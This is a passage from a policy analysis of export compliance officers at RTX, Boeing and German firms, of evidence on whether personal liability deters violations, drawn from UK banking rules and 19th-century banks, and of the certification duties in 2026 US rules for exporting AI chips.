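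Candidates could not have worked for or represented RTX in the previous five years, unless the director granted a waiver. The person appointed also had to agree not to do either until five years after the agreement ends, which means August 2032 at the earliest. An officer therefore cannot hope for a job at RTX as a reward for leniency. But companies nominate the candidates, so an officer who wants similar work elsewhere has a reason not to seem too difficult. DDTC can reject nominees, which also gives the officer a reason not to seem too lenient.

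The officer reports directly to the chief executive, or to a deputy whom DDTC accepts. RTX must give the officer "full and complete access" to the staff, records, facilities and technical information connected with its arms exports, except legally privileged material. This goes further than an empowered official's right to inquire into a proposed deal, because the officer can also examine exports for which nobody sought a license. That matters at RTX, which attributes most of the violations to old classification errors at companies it had acquired or merged with. Under the agreement, RTX had 15 months to review the classification of all the defense articles it makes, under the officer's supervision. It could skip items it certified as already correctly classified.

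The officer sends a status report to the chief executive and DDTC every six months, with findings, recommendations and what happened to earlier ones. RTX may add its comments in a separate annex. Between reports, the officer may take any export problem straight to DDTC, and must tell DDTC about any difficulty in doing the job. An empowered official has no duty to tell DDTC when the chief executive lifts a compliance hold. Under the agreement, RTX keeps its credit for voluntary disclosures whatever these reports contain, so it has less reason to hide problems from the officer.

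The director of DDTC's compliance office can remove an officer who performs badly. The agreement mentions no equivalent power for RTX. If RTX takes more than 45 days to replace a departed officer, the agreement is extended by the length of the vacancy, which discourages the company from leaving the post empty.

The outsider must serve for at least two years (U.S. State Department, 2024). That minimum ended in late August 2026, so RTX may now ask DDTC to let an employee take over. The employee would have the same powers and reporting duties, but someone who expects to stay at RTX after the agreement ends may be slower to complain to DDTC about the chief executive.

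RTX pays for the officer's assistants, whom DDTC must approve, and presumably for the officer as well. The net cost may be less than the amount it spends, because RTX can count approved spending on reforms against the suspended $100 million of its penalty and must pay only what remains at the end. If the officer and assistants cost $5 million a year, RTX could ask DDTC to credit $15 million against the suspended half over three years. Hiring a cheaper officer would save RTX money only if its approved spending would otherwise exceed $100 million.

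The agreement gives the officer duties to monitor, oversee and report, but it does not list a power to stop shipments. DDTC could have approved one in the written delegation of authority that RTX had to give the officer. Without that power, an officer who learned of a suspicious crate at the loading dock would have to call DDTC or persuade the chief executive to hold it. RTX would have reason to take a call to DDTC seriously, because DDTC can inspect its sites with minimal notice and State reserved the right to debar the company if it fails to carry out the agreement.

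The agreement also sets no personal penalty for an officer who overlooks a violation. Removal is the only sanction it mentions, although an officer who lied to DDTC could, like anyone else, be prosecuted for making a false statement.

### Boeing, and a much smaller company

Boeing accepted a similar officer in February 2024, when it settled 199 alleged violations for $51 million. That was DDTC's largest stand-alone fine since 2011, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (2024), though RTX's penalty soon exceeded it. The U.S. State Department (2024) required an outside officer for at least 24 months of the 36-month agreement. Clifford Chance's *Sky-High Penalty* (2024) reports that the officer answers directly to Boeing's chief executive and two separate auditors must examine the company. RTX needs only one audit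 unless DDTC orders another.

Boeing already had hundreds of full-time trade compliance staff, as Clifford Chance points out, so it had people who knew the rules. Some of the allegations concern promises it did not keep. According to the U.S. State Department's proposed charging letter, in October 2019 Boeing sent controlled data about the new Air Force One aircraft to five Indian employees at its engineering center in India without permission. Boeing told DDTC it would train staff and revise its procedures. In August 2020, an employee forwarded an email with more controlled data about the aircraft to two employees at the same center.

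In Australia, an employee of a subcontractor changed employers and no longer worked for a company that DDTC had approved to receive certain classified data. Boeing said it would apply to add the new employer, but it took more than seven months to submit the application and then omitted the employer.

In both cases Boeing proposed the remedy and was responsible for carrying it out. An outside officer who has to tell DDTC every six months what happened to earlier recommendations would probably have noticed the missing employer, though perhaps not the forwarded email.

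Another allegation resembles the Lesmeister and Gormley cases. A trade compliance specialist at Aviall, a Boeing subsidiary, fabricated five export licenses in 2018, and Boeing shipped parts to Portugal and Turkey seven times without real licenses. Boeing reported this to DDTC, and the resulting charges are against Boeing. As part of their settlements, Boeing and RTX both agreed to install automated export compliance systems, and RTX's must track each request for authorization from start to finish. Forging an approval would be harder if colleagues could look up the application.

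Darling Industries received a lighter version, with an internal special compliance officer and an 18-month agreement. Cost may explain the difference. State suspended half of Darling's $400,000 penalty, and an experienced outsider's fees could have used up most of that half. But an insider is a riskier choice at a small company, where the officer may have worked for years alongside the people who broke the rules.

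### Whether the settlements work

The evidence that special compliance officers reduce violations is thin. RTX and its predecessor companies had been in trouble with regulators over export controls before, according to Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024). BAE Systems plc settled with DDTC in 2011, and its American subsidiary did so in August 2026. A large group can therefore settle with DDTC and later have to settle again. But 15 years separate the two BAE agreements, and RTX inherited many of its problems through acquisitions, so neither history is a good test of whether an officer reduces violations.

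Comparing the number of violations before and after an officer's appointment would not show whether the appointment worked either. A good officer finds violations that others missed, so disclosures may rise. RTX's agreement resolved civil liability for more than 100 disclosures, which could reflect very poor controls, a company that had begun to look hard for its own mistakes, or quite possibly both.

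The officers' own reports and the audits would be the most useful evidence. The RTX agreement commits State to publishing the charging letter, the agreement and the order, but not the reports or audits. Boeing's agreement runs until at least February 2027 and RTX's until at least August 2027. RTX's can run longer if DDTC's compliance director is not satisfied that the company's program is adequate, which gives RTX a reason to listen to its officer in the final year.

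RTX has also had to accept an independent monitor, a different kind of overseer. In October 2024 its subsidiary Raytheon agreed to pay more than $950 million over allegations that included bribing a Qatari official to win contracts. The settlement also covered a failure to disclose the payments to the State Department, according to Willkie's *Raytheon agrees to pay more than $950 million to resolve allegations* (2024). RTX told investors that the monitor must be acceptable to the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

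An empowered official depends on sales and finance staff to reveal commissions and fees, and so could easily have missed those payments. Radical Compliance's *RTX, Part II* (2024) calls the special compliance officer's task a "soup-to-nuts transformation" of the export program. But an officer who focuses on exports might not find a bribe hidden in the accounts.

### Germany puts a board member in charge

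Germany's *Ausfuhrverantwortlicher*, or export officer, is a permanent post, whether or not the company has broken any rules. The role goes back to the export scandals around 1990. In 1989 it emerged that the German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. A German court later sentenced the company's former head to five years in prison. Other German firms had supplied Iraq's weapons programs. In November 1990 the federal government adopted principles for judging whether arms exporters were reliable.

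The government replaced these principles with a new version in 2001 (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, *Bekanntmachung der Grundsätze der Bundesregierung zur Prüfung der Zuverlässigkeit von Exporteuren*, 2001). One stated aim is to keep unreliable people and companies away from weapons of war and the export of arms-related goods. A company applying for a license covered by the principles must name an export officer from its top management. Depending on the type of company, this means a member of the management board, a managing director or a partner entitled to represent the firm.

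Germany's licensing authority is BAFA, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. Its guide for exporters, *Internal Compliance Programmes* (2018), sums up the principle as "Export control is a matter for the boss!" A company with several managing directors must appoint as export officer the one whose assigned duties include the shipments that need licenses. An American compliance specialist with authority over export policy can be an empowered official, but a German in the same job could only work under the export officer.

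The officer must organize export control in the company and select, train and supervise the staff who do it. BAFA expanded on these duties in 2020. Oppenhoff's *Revision of the Principles on the Reliability of Exporters* describes new detail on risk analysis, record-keeping, whistleblowing and physical security, and warns companies against copying a standard compliance program.

These duties cover more than license applications. Nobody at Darling sought a license for the rubber compound, but a German export officer there would still have been responsible for the company's lack of training and its lack of a procedure for classifying products.

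A German company has to name an export officer only if it needs certain licenses, mainly those for arms and listed dual-use goods. It can use a general license without submitting an individual application to BAFA. According to Luther's *News on export control* (2026), Germany widened several general licenses in February 2026, partly so that BAFA and exporters could concentrate on difficult cases. A company that needs only general licenses might never have to name an officer.

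### What the German officer signs

The officer signs a form called AV1, which appoints them and confirms that they know their duties. Another member of management signs it too, if there is one. For ordinary individual licenses, BAFA generally accepts this form as assurance that the company has suitable controls, and does not inspect them unless something seems wrong. When a company wants a global license, which covers many shipments to many customers, BAFA first reads its written procedures and then visits to see whether they work.

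For weapons of war, such as tanks and missiles, BAFA's guide requires the officer to sign each license application personally. The 2001 principles allow exceptions if the officer accepts responsibility for the application in writing. For other goods, the officer can let employees sign but must complete a second form, AV2, accepting responsibility for those applications. BAFA's *Änderung der Bekanntmachung zu den Grundsätzen der Bundesregierung zur Prüfung der Zuverlässigkeit* (2023) extended the validity of this declaration from one year to two, as part of a drive to make export procedures more efficient.

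The AV2 form allows an executive to take responsibility for two years of applications without reading any of them, whereas an empowered official at least sees each one. But the German officer can hire more staff or stop taking orders from a doubtful region, and many empowered officials can do neither.

The officer has the rank to stop a shipment but also has to care about the company's sales. BAFA's guide addresses this conflict through the export control staff below the officer. It calls for them to be as independent of sales as possible, to have direct access to the officer, and to have "unrestricted authority" to halt a transaction temporarily. The same staff should also release the transaction. The guide is not legally binding, but BAFA applies its criteria when it reviews global license applications and when it has doubts about a company.

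A managing director who is also the export officer could still pressure those staff to release a shipment. The employees would then have nobody above them in the compliance chain to complain to, except perhaps the rest of the board, whereas RTX's officer could go to DDTC.

### How doubts about one person block a company's licenses

BAFA can suspend decisions on a company's license applications because of suspicions about its export officer. Under the 2001 principles, it needs factual indications that the officer may have broken the relevant rules. The suspected breach must be more than trivial, and serious enough that, if confirmed, it would suggest the company was unwilling or unable to comply. BAFA then generally waits until the facts are clear, whether or not prosecutors have opened an investigation.

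Suppose a German manufacturer has 30 export licence applications pending when BAFA receives evidence that the manufacturer's export officer ignored warnings about a shipment to Iran. BAFA could leave all 30 undecided, including those for unrelated customers in friendly countries. Oppenhoff warns that a company may then fail to meet its contracts.

If BAFA confirms the suspicion, the authorities must refuse an application for weapons of war and revoke licenses already granted. For other goods, they should normally refuse the application, but they weigh the seriousness of the breach, the type and quantity of goods, and the exporter's circumstances, and they may also revoke existing licenses.

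The company can avoid all this by taking steps that make future compliance look secure. Replacing the officer is enough only if there are no doubts about the successor and the old officer has no further connection with exports that need licenses. Giving the job to another board member while the old officer stays on the board is usually not enough, because the principles treat the whole board as responsible for basic company policy. These conditions make it harder for a company to blame one executive and change nothing else.

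The suspension gives the rest of the board a strong financial reason to watch the export officer. It also allows suspicion alone to harm a company and employees who did nothing wrong. The ITAR's bar on people accused of crimes requires a criminal charge, but a German company can go without new licenses before prosecutors have opened a case.

### Personal liability in Germany

Under German law, only people can be convicted of crimes, so the export officer is an obvious person to investigate. Companies can still receive large fines and lose the entire proceeds of an illegal sale. BAFA describes the officer as legally obliged to step in against foreseeable and preventable violations, so failing to act can lead to punishment.

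According to BAFA's 2018 description of the law, intentionally breaking an arms embargo carried one to ten years in prison, and intentionally exporting without a required license carried up to five years. Recklessly breaking an arms embargo carried up to three years. Other negligent violations were generally administrative offenses, with maximum fines of €500,000 or €30,000, depending on the rule broken.

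These maximum sentences are shorter than the 20 years possible in the United States, but German prosecutors have less to prove. Under German law, a person acts intentionally if they think a violation is possible and accept it. Brandt suspected that some of the Canadian cameras were going elsewhere and chose not to ask. American prosecutors would have to prove willfulness as well as conscious avoidance, while German prosecutors might only have to prove that he considered an illegal export possible and went along with it.

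Managers can also be fined for failing, even through carelessness, to take measures that would have prevented a violation, such as setting up an effective compliance program. This offense applies when the manager is not already liable for the violation itself. A German export officer can therefore be fined over a shipment they knew nothing about. The company may also sue its managers for damages.

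An exporter who misunderstood the law because of a consultant's mistake may escape punishment only if the consultant was competent and objective and had no interest of their own in the answer. An export officer who relies on a sales agent's assurance that no license is needed would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

BAFA's guide describes reporting one's own violations as optional, and doing so brings formal benefits only for certain negligent violations. However, exporters must tell BAFA if they know that an unlisted product is meant for a sensitive use, such as a chemical weapons program, and then wait for its decision. RTX's special compliance officer regularly provides information to the government, but neither of these rules gives the export officer that role.

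### The three designs compared

RTX's officer has the most independence but no stated power over shipments, while the German officer has power over shipments but the least independence from the business. The empowered official falls between the two. They have a protected right to refuse to sign an application, but can use it only when someone brings them one.

| | Empowered official | Special compliance officer (RTX agreement) | German export officer |
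|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Employee with authority over policy or management | Outsider for at least two years, reporting to the chief executive | Member of top management |
| Independence | May refuse to sign without penalty, but the employer appoints and pays them | DDTC approves and can remove them; five-year bar on working for RTX before and after | Little, since they also help run the business |
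| Power to stop exports | Can refuse to sign an application; holding goods depends on company policy | None listed, but can go to the chief executive and DDTC | Yes, through their rank; BAFA expects specialist staff to have it too |
| Duty to report to government | Transfers involving restricted countries such as China and Iran, as for anyone else | Every six months, and whenever they have difficulty doing the job | Known sensitive uses of unlisted goods, as for any exporter |
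| Personal exposure | Prison for willful violations; civil penalties without proof of intent; debarment | Removal by DDTC; otherwise only the general law | Prison for intentional violations; fines for negligence, including poor supervision |

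## Whether personal liability changes conduct

Governments that punish individuals for export violations expect the threat of punishment to make others more careful. In the simplest theory, a person refrains from a violation when the chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss it would cause them, exceeds their personal gain. Whether the threat works therefore depends heavily on who faces it.

### Two employees and one doubtful sale

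Suppose a company has a $5 million order and some signs that the customer is hiding the real end user. The figures in this example are invented. If the sale is illegal, there is a 10% chance that the government finds out and, if it does, a 10% chance that it pursues the individual who let the sale through. That person therefore has a 1% chance of being punished. The punishment would cost them $300,000 in fines and legal fees and $200,000 in lost earnings, so their expected loss is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000.

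A salaried compliance officer gains little by signing without asking questions. Doing so saves some work and avoids an argument with the sales department, which might be worth $3,000 to the officer. The $5,000 cost of personal liability is greater, so the officer asks questions.

A sales executive on a 3% commission would earn $150,000 from the same order. The expected loss is still $5,000, so the executive pushes the sale through. To deter the executive, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 30%, or the punishment would have to cost more than $15 million.

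Small changes in the officer's circumstances can reverse the officer's decision too.

| Person and circumstances | Gain from going ahead | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | $3,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Asks questions |
| Sales executive on commission | $150,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Goes ahead |
| Officer whose employer pays fines and legal fees | $3,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | Signs |
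| Officer who fears dismissal | $13,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Signs |
| Officer, with detection at 4% instead of 10% | $3,000 | 0.4% | $500,000 | $2,000 | Signs |

The officer who fears dismissal sees a 10% chance that they will lose their job if they object, which would be a loss of $100,000. Avoiding that risk is worth $10,000 to them, on top of the original $3,000. The government could restore the deterrent by raising the chance of punishment above 2.6%. The company could restore it by convincing the officer that the chance of dismissal is below 2%, which is probably cheaper and certainly quicker.

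Indemnity does less damage in practice than in the table, because it generally covers carelessness but not knowing violations.

In all these cases, deterrence depends on how likely the employee thinks punishment is. An officer who had studied the published export cases might put that chance well below 1% for any violation less serious than forgery or deceit. This estimate of deterrence also leaves out conscience, which probably influences compliance officers more than the size of any fine.

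### Why the evidence comes from banks

Very little research on the effects of personal liability concerns export controls, and no published study appears to measure whether such liability reduces export violations. The nearest material is descriptive, such as a Bureau of Industry and Security summary of universities' self-disclosures, at least nine of which involved unauthorized exports to parties on the Entity List. The summary reports that universities responded with more training, more compliance staff and better tracking, but it does not compare institutions where individuals faced penalties with those where they did not.

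Such a comparison would be hard to make because many export violations become known only when a company reports them, and employees who fear personal liability might report fewer violations while committing just as many. Banks are easier to study because regulators inspect them routinely and several countries have recently made named bankers accountable for particular parts of the business.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

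Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and extended it fully to insurers in 2018. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame for the 2008 financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Under the regime, a bank's most senior people need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. The firm itself must certify every year that staff below them who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

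Like a German export officer, a British senior manager answers for an area of business, including things that nobody brought to them to sign.

The most favorable figures come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 120 answered. Among those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behavior in the industry.

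Banks have obvious reasons not to tell their regulator that a major reform achieved nothing, and the PRA itself advised some caution about the survey. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects instead that the sample was less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. Sample size seems the smaller problem, since 120 well-chosen institutions can represent 1,500, and surveying all of them would not have removed their incentive to answer favourably.

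The PRA also cites a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body, which asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than executives to overstate the regime's benefits. But the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the population surveyed widened over those years.

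Interviews give a more mixed picture. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. Some described more careful decisions and clearer records of who had made them, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk. According to the abstract of the full study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), the participants all appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but disagreed about culture and professionalism. Several also had the impression that firms had worked hard on the regime in 2016 and that regulators had since turned to other things.

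Australia has a similar law for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organizations and found that executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently as a result of the law. This evidence, too, comes from the accounts of executives covered by the law and the people who report to them.

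These studies give reasonably good evidence that naming responsible individuals improves records and gets senior people's attention. The British figures are poor evidence of whether fewer people break the rules. A firm must notify the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaching the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who between them held roughly 7,850 posts. The low number may mean that senior managers behaved very well, or that firms preferred a quiet departure to a formal warning they would have to report. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to notify, which suggests that it suspected some underreporting.

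Data on pay are also inconclusive. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. But separate rules on bankers' pay were already in force, and the PRA could not confirm that the new regime had any additional effect.

The regime has not prevented every disaster. According to the Swiss law firm Vischer, it already covered at least one senior executive in Credit Suisse's London office who was involved in the Archegos scandal, which arose from the bank's dealings with a failed investment fund. But one failure is weak evidence against a deterrent, because nobody can count the losses it prevented.

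### What Britain is cutting back

In April 2026 the UK government announced in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that it would cut much of the regime's paperwork while keeping senior managers personally accountable. The announcement followed a consultation that drew 58 responses. The government intends to remove the annual certification of less senior staff from legislation and leave regulators to write lighter rules. Firms will be able to fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden of the regime.

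Firms with many certified staff said annual certification required thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced accountability below the top level and worried that standards would become less consistent without it. The legislative changes need an act of Parliament, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, made narrower changes to its own rules. Most took effect on April 24, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

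Many of the respondents were firms that bear the cost, so their complaints deserve some skepticism, as the earlier praise does. Still, the experience is a warning for any system that relies on signatures. A manager who signs one certificate after an investigation may think about it, but a manager who signs several hundred every January will probably sign them without thinking.

The British government also plans to repeal the statutory duty to notify regulators of conduct breaches, though regulators could put a similar duty in their own rules. If they do not, Britain will lose one of its few measures of misconduct by senior managers.

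### Bankers whose wives' property was at risk

The best evidence on actual rule-breaking comes from national banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, which Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) studied in *For Richer, for Poorer*. Shareholders had "double liability", meaning that if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and owe up to the same amount again. The presidents who ran the banks usually owned many of the shares.

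Under the older common law, a woman's property passed to her husband when she married, so a failed bank's creditors could reach it. Starting in the 1840s, the New England states passed laws that let newly married women keep their own property. A bank president who married after his state's law therefore had less to lose than one who married before it, even if both ran similar banks in the same state and year. Comparing the two groups is a fairly good substitute for a random experiment, since few men can have timed their marriage with a future bank failure in mind.

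The researchers traced the marriages of 546 of the 687 presidents and compared banks, controlling for the president's location, age and age at first marriage. Presidents with protected family wealth took more risk. Their banks' ratio of loans and securities to capital was 9.6 percentage points higher (the average ratio was about 134%). The difference was largest for presidents with the richest wives, as one would expect if the protection caused it.

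Their banks also broke more lending rules. A national bank could not legally lend any individual more than 10% of its capital on personal security, but a dishonest president could record a larger loan as something else. Many of these loans were discovered only after the financial panic of 1873. Protection was associated with a typical bank moving from the middle of the ranking to about the 70th percentile for oversized loans, and to about the 82nd for loans secured on real estate, which were also generally illegal. Oversized loans are the better measure of rule-breaking, because a bank could lawfully take real estate as extra security when an existing loan went bad.

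In Providence, Rhode Island, three banks lent far more than the limit to one textile company, which then went bankrupt. All three bank presidents had married after the property law. They lost their posts, but nobody took them to court. Official sanctions in this period were weak, so the risk to the presidents' own money was probably the main deterrent.

This study is stronger evidence than the surveys because Koudijs and colleagues used bank examiners' records rather than bankers' assessments of themselves. But a bank president, unlike a compliance employee, set the bank's policy and shared in its profits. If the bank failed, he bore a loss almost automatically, without a prosecutor having to prove what he knew. The result therefore supports liability for owners and chief executives much more than for salaried officials, who have no profits to give up and will probably escape punishment even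 if a deal goes wrong.

### Thomas Haider and the power he did not use

Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American company that transfers money between local outlets. Criminals were using some of the outlets to collect money from people they had deceived. *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2017) describes what Haider admitted.

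MoneyGram's fraud department proposed a policy for disciplining or closing outlets with a high risk of fraud, and Haider had a draft by March 2007. The sales department objected, and the company did not adopt a policy while he worked there. In April 2007 the fraud department recommended closing some outlets in Canada and sent Haider details of 49. Over six months, those 49 had accounted for about 58% of reported fraud in MoneyGram transfers to Canada. Four of them, run by one man, had drawn 150 fraud reports and cost customers more than $300,000.

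Haider had the final authority to close outlets over fraud. Facing resistance from the sales department, he left most of the 49 open. He had also organized the compliance program so that the fraud department's figures generally did not reach the analysts who reported suspicious transactions to the government.

The Treasury Department's financial crimes agency assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider in December 2014, according to Steptoe. He asked a federal court to dismiss the case, and the judge refused in January 2016. In May 2017 he settled for $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban on compliance work at any money transmitter.

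The settlement rests largely on what Haider failed to do. Unlike the export compliance employees whom the government has punished, he forged nothing, and the admissions describe no personal profit. He was an attractive target because he had both the information and the authority to act on it. An empowered official who can stop shipments would be in a similar position.

The long delay weakens the case as a deterrent. Haider left MoneyGram in 2008 and settled nine years later. In 2007 the sales department's displeasure was immediate, while a penalty must have seemed remote. There is no good evidence on whether other compliance officers closed more outlets after reading about him.

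### Objections to personal liability

Haider's case also illustrates the complaint that compliance officers become scapegoats, since the sales department resisted closing the outlets but the compliance officer was penalized. The risk is greater for someone with less power than Haider, especially if the company can earn leniency by handing over evidence against an employee. The sensible response is to match liability to authority and extend it to the people who profit. The UK regime does this by covering chief executives and heads of large business areas, whose liability depends on whether they took reasonable steps. If only the compliance officer were liable, the sales executive would keep the $150,000 commission.

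It is less clear that liability drives good candidates away. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting people with the skills they needed, although some found it hard to attract technology specialists from outside finance. Hickman and Brener heard that candidates for part-time board posts were sometimes put off. But their interviewees did not support stories of executives demanding "danger money", and generally thought the regime had made little difference.

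However, firms can more easily see who took a job than who never applied. After Sweden introduced fines of up to €5 million for directors of financial firms in 2015, the directors who joined were less experienced than those who left, and directors' pay rose. An empowered official in middle management faces personal liability, as a senior banker does, but earns less, so the British results may understate how much liability deters people from taking the role.

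Officers might also block lawful trade to protect themselves. An officer who refuses a legal $5 million sale costs the company its profit but loses nothing personally unless management complains. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described "cover your back" behavior, which is what one would expect from this incentive. However, Koudijs and colleagues studied about 1,000 manufacturers to see whether cautious bankers had left local industry short of money, and found that firms were just as likely to invest in steam power where the local bank presidents had more to lose. This is mildly encouraging, but lending to manufacturers is very different from approving exports.

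Fear of dismissal makes an officer sign bad deals, but it also discourages the officer from refusing good ones. A company that protects its officer from retaliation will therefore have to accept some unnecessary refusals. It can limit them by giving the officer a quick way to resolve doubts, such as a second reviewer or a request to the government for a ruling.

The most worrying objection is that bad news will stop reaching the officer. An officer who can be held liable for knowing about a problem may prefer not to know, and colleagues may keep quiet out of kindness or to get a deal through. However, Banking Exchange reports that William Dudley, when he was head of the New York Federal Reserve, thought personal liability might lead senior managers to encourage staff to "speak up earlier about emerging risks".

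Which of them is right probably depends on what the law punishes. If officers are liable only for what they knew, they benefit from not knowing, and the doctrine of conscious avoidance only partly removes that benefit. If they must also take reasonable steps to find out, having received no warnings is no defense, and Dudley's prediction becomes more plausible. The criminal side of American export law mostly follows the first approach, while the UK regime and Germany's fines for poor supervision follow the second.

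## Who certifies AI chip exports today

AI chips fall under the EAR, which do not require an empowered official. The Oregon manufacturer needs a signer who meets four legal conditions to apply to export $600,000 of thermal cameras, but a company applying to export $600 million of AI servers can have anyone sign. Until November 2026, the company could often ship servers to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore without anyone signing a license application.

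### Who may apply to BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, which covers applications under the EAR, allows only a person in the United States to apply for a license to export from there. The applicant must be the exporter, the US party with authority to decide whether the goods leave. In some sales arranged by the foreign buyer, a US agent may apply with the buyer's written authorization. "Person" includes companies, so the rule identifies a responsible business without identifying the employee responsible.

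A company that registers for BIS's electronic filing system names a person as account administrator. The administrator certifies that the registration details are correct and complete, and that he or she has authority to register the company and run its account. The administrator can then add other users, and any of them may submit license applications. BIS may refuse a submission if it has reason to believe the user lacks authority, but it has no duty to check and generally assumes that users have the authority they appear to have.

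Part 748 does not require these people to understand export law or have any seniority, and it does not protect a user who refuses to submit an application. The official at R.E. Darling, who according to DDTC did not understand the export laws and had no authority over policy, would have met BIS's requirements.

The application places stricter duties on the company. The applicant must disclose every party to the deal and must correct what it told Commerce for as long as the license is valid, even after it has shipped everything. But that duty belongs to the applicant, and if the employee who filed the application has moved to another job, noticing that the facts have changed may be nobody's responsibility.

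An application to send computers to mainland China also needs an end-user statement from the Chinese government, regardless of the computers' value. The exporter cannot ship until it has a copy, and it must still tell BIS if it knows anything inconsistent with the statement.

### Which chips qualify under the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, sets out the most detailed certifications for AI chips. Before then, BIS presumed that it would deny applications to send advanced AI chips to China. Under the new rule, it reviews some of these applications case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications or commits to supplying them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

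A chip qualifies if it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just qualifies, so BIS probably chose the limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not qualify.

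The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips would travel to China from a third country, or if a Chinese company wants them for an office elsewhere. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

### What the exporter certifies about supply

The exporter has to show that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The total processing performance of the chips it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. For example, if those US customers have received a million H200s, the exporter may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

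Nvidia would have these shipment figures, but a server maker applying to export the same chips would presumably have to ask Nvidia for them. The promise about factory capacity is harder for anyone to certify, because it requires predicting what a chip factory would otherwise have produced, and for whom.

### What the exporter certifies about the recipient

The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence or weapons use and that prohibited parties will not get remote access to them. For the other matters, the rule asks for something weaker than a guarantee. The exporter must:

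- obtain a description of the recipient's procedures for checking its own customers, and pass it to BIS;
- list the intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- describe the physical security at the recipient's site;
- verify, if the recipient rents out computing power, that it will not transfer AI models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

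Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s. The exporter can read the company's customer-screening policy and perhaps visit the building, but it cannot see who logs in. The rule allows the exporter to verify some of these points "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice means asking the cloud company. The Oregon official has the same problem with the Canadian vehicle builder. However, cameras have to be physically moved before someone else can use them, while a cloud company can give a new customer access to its chips in minutes.

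BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It also estimated that the rule would bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That cannot include checking a Chinese cloud company's customers. The estimate is probably a standard figure for filling in the form, but it is no evidence that BIS expected the person filing to investigate much.

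### What the testing lab adds

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The lab may test a sample that it selects itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no stake in the deal apart from its fee.

The lab's statement makes it difficult for an exporter to ship a chip more powerful than the one described. It is also the only statement in the package from someone who does not profit if the sale goes through. The exporter does choose the lab, so a lab that wants repeat business has some reason to be accommodating. But BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and all exporters using that lab then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

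The lab certifies only what the chip can do. It has no role in establishing where the chip goes or who uses it, which matter most for diversion.

### The rules in December 2026

The January certifications still appear to be in force. The latest big change, an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deals mainly with data centers outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the January certifications among the rule's main changes.

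The November rule closes a large gap. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore generally rent the same chip in Malaysia. For most of 2026, exporters had to list the Chinese companies that would remotely use H200s sent to Shanghai, but not those that would remotely use better chips sent to Kuala Lumpur.

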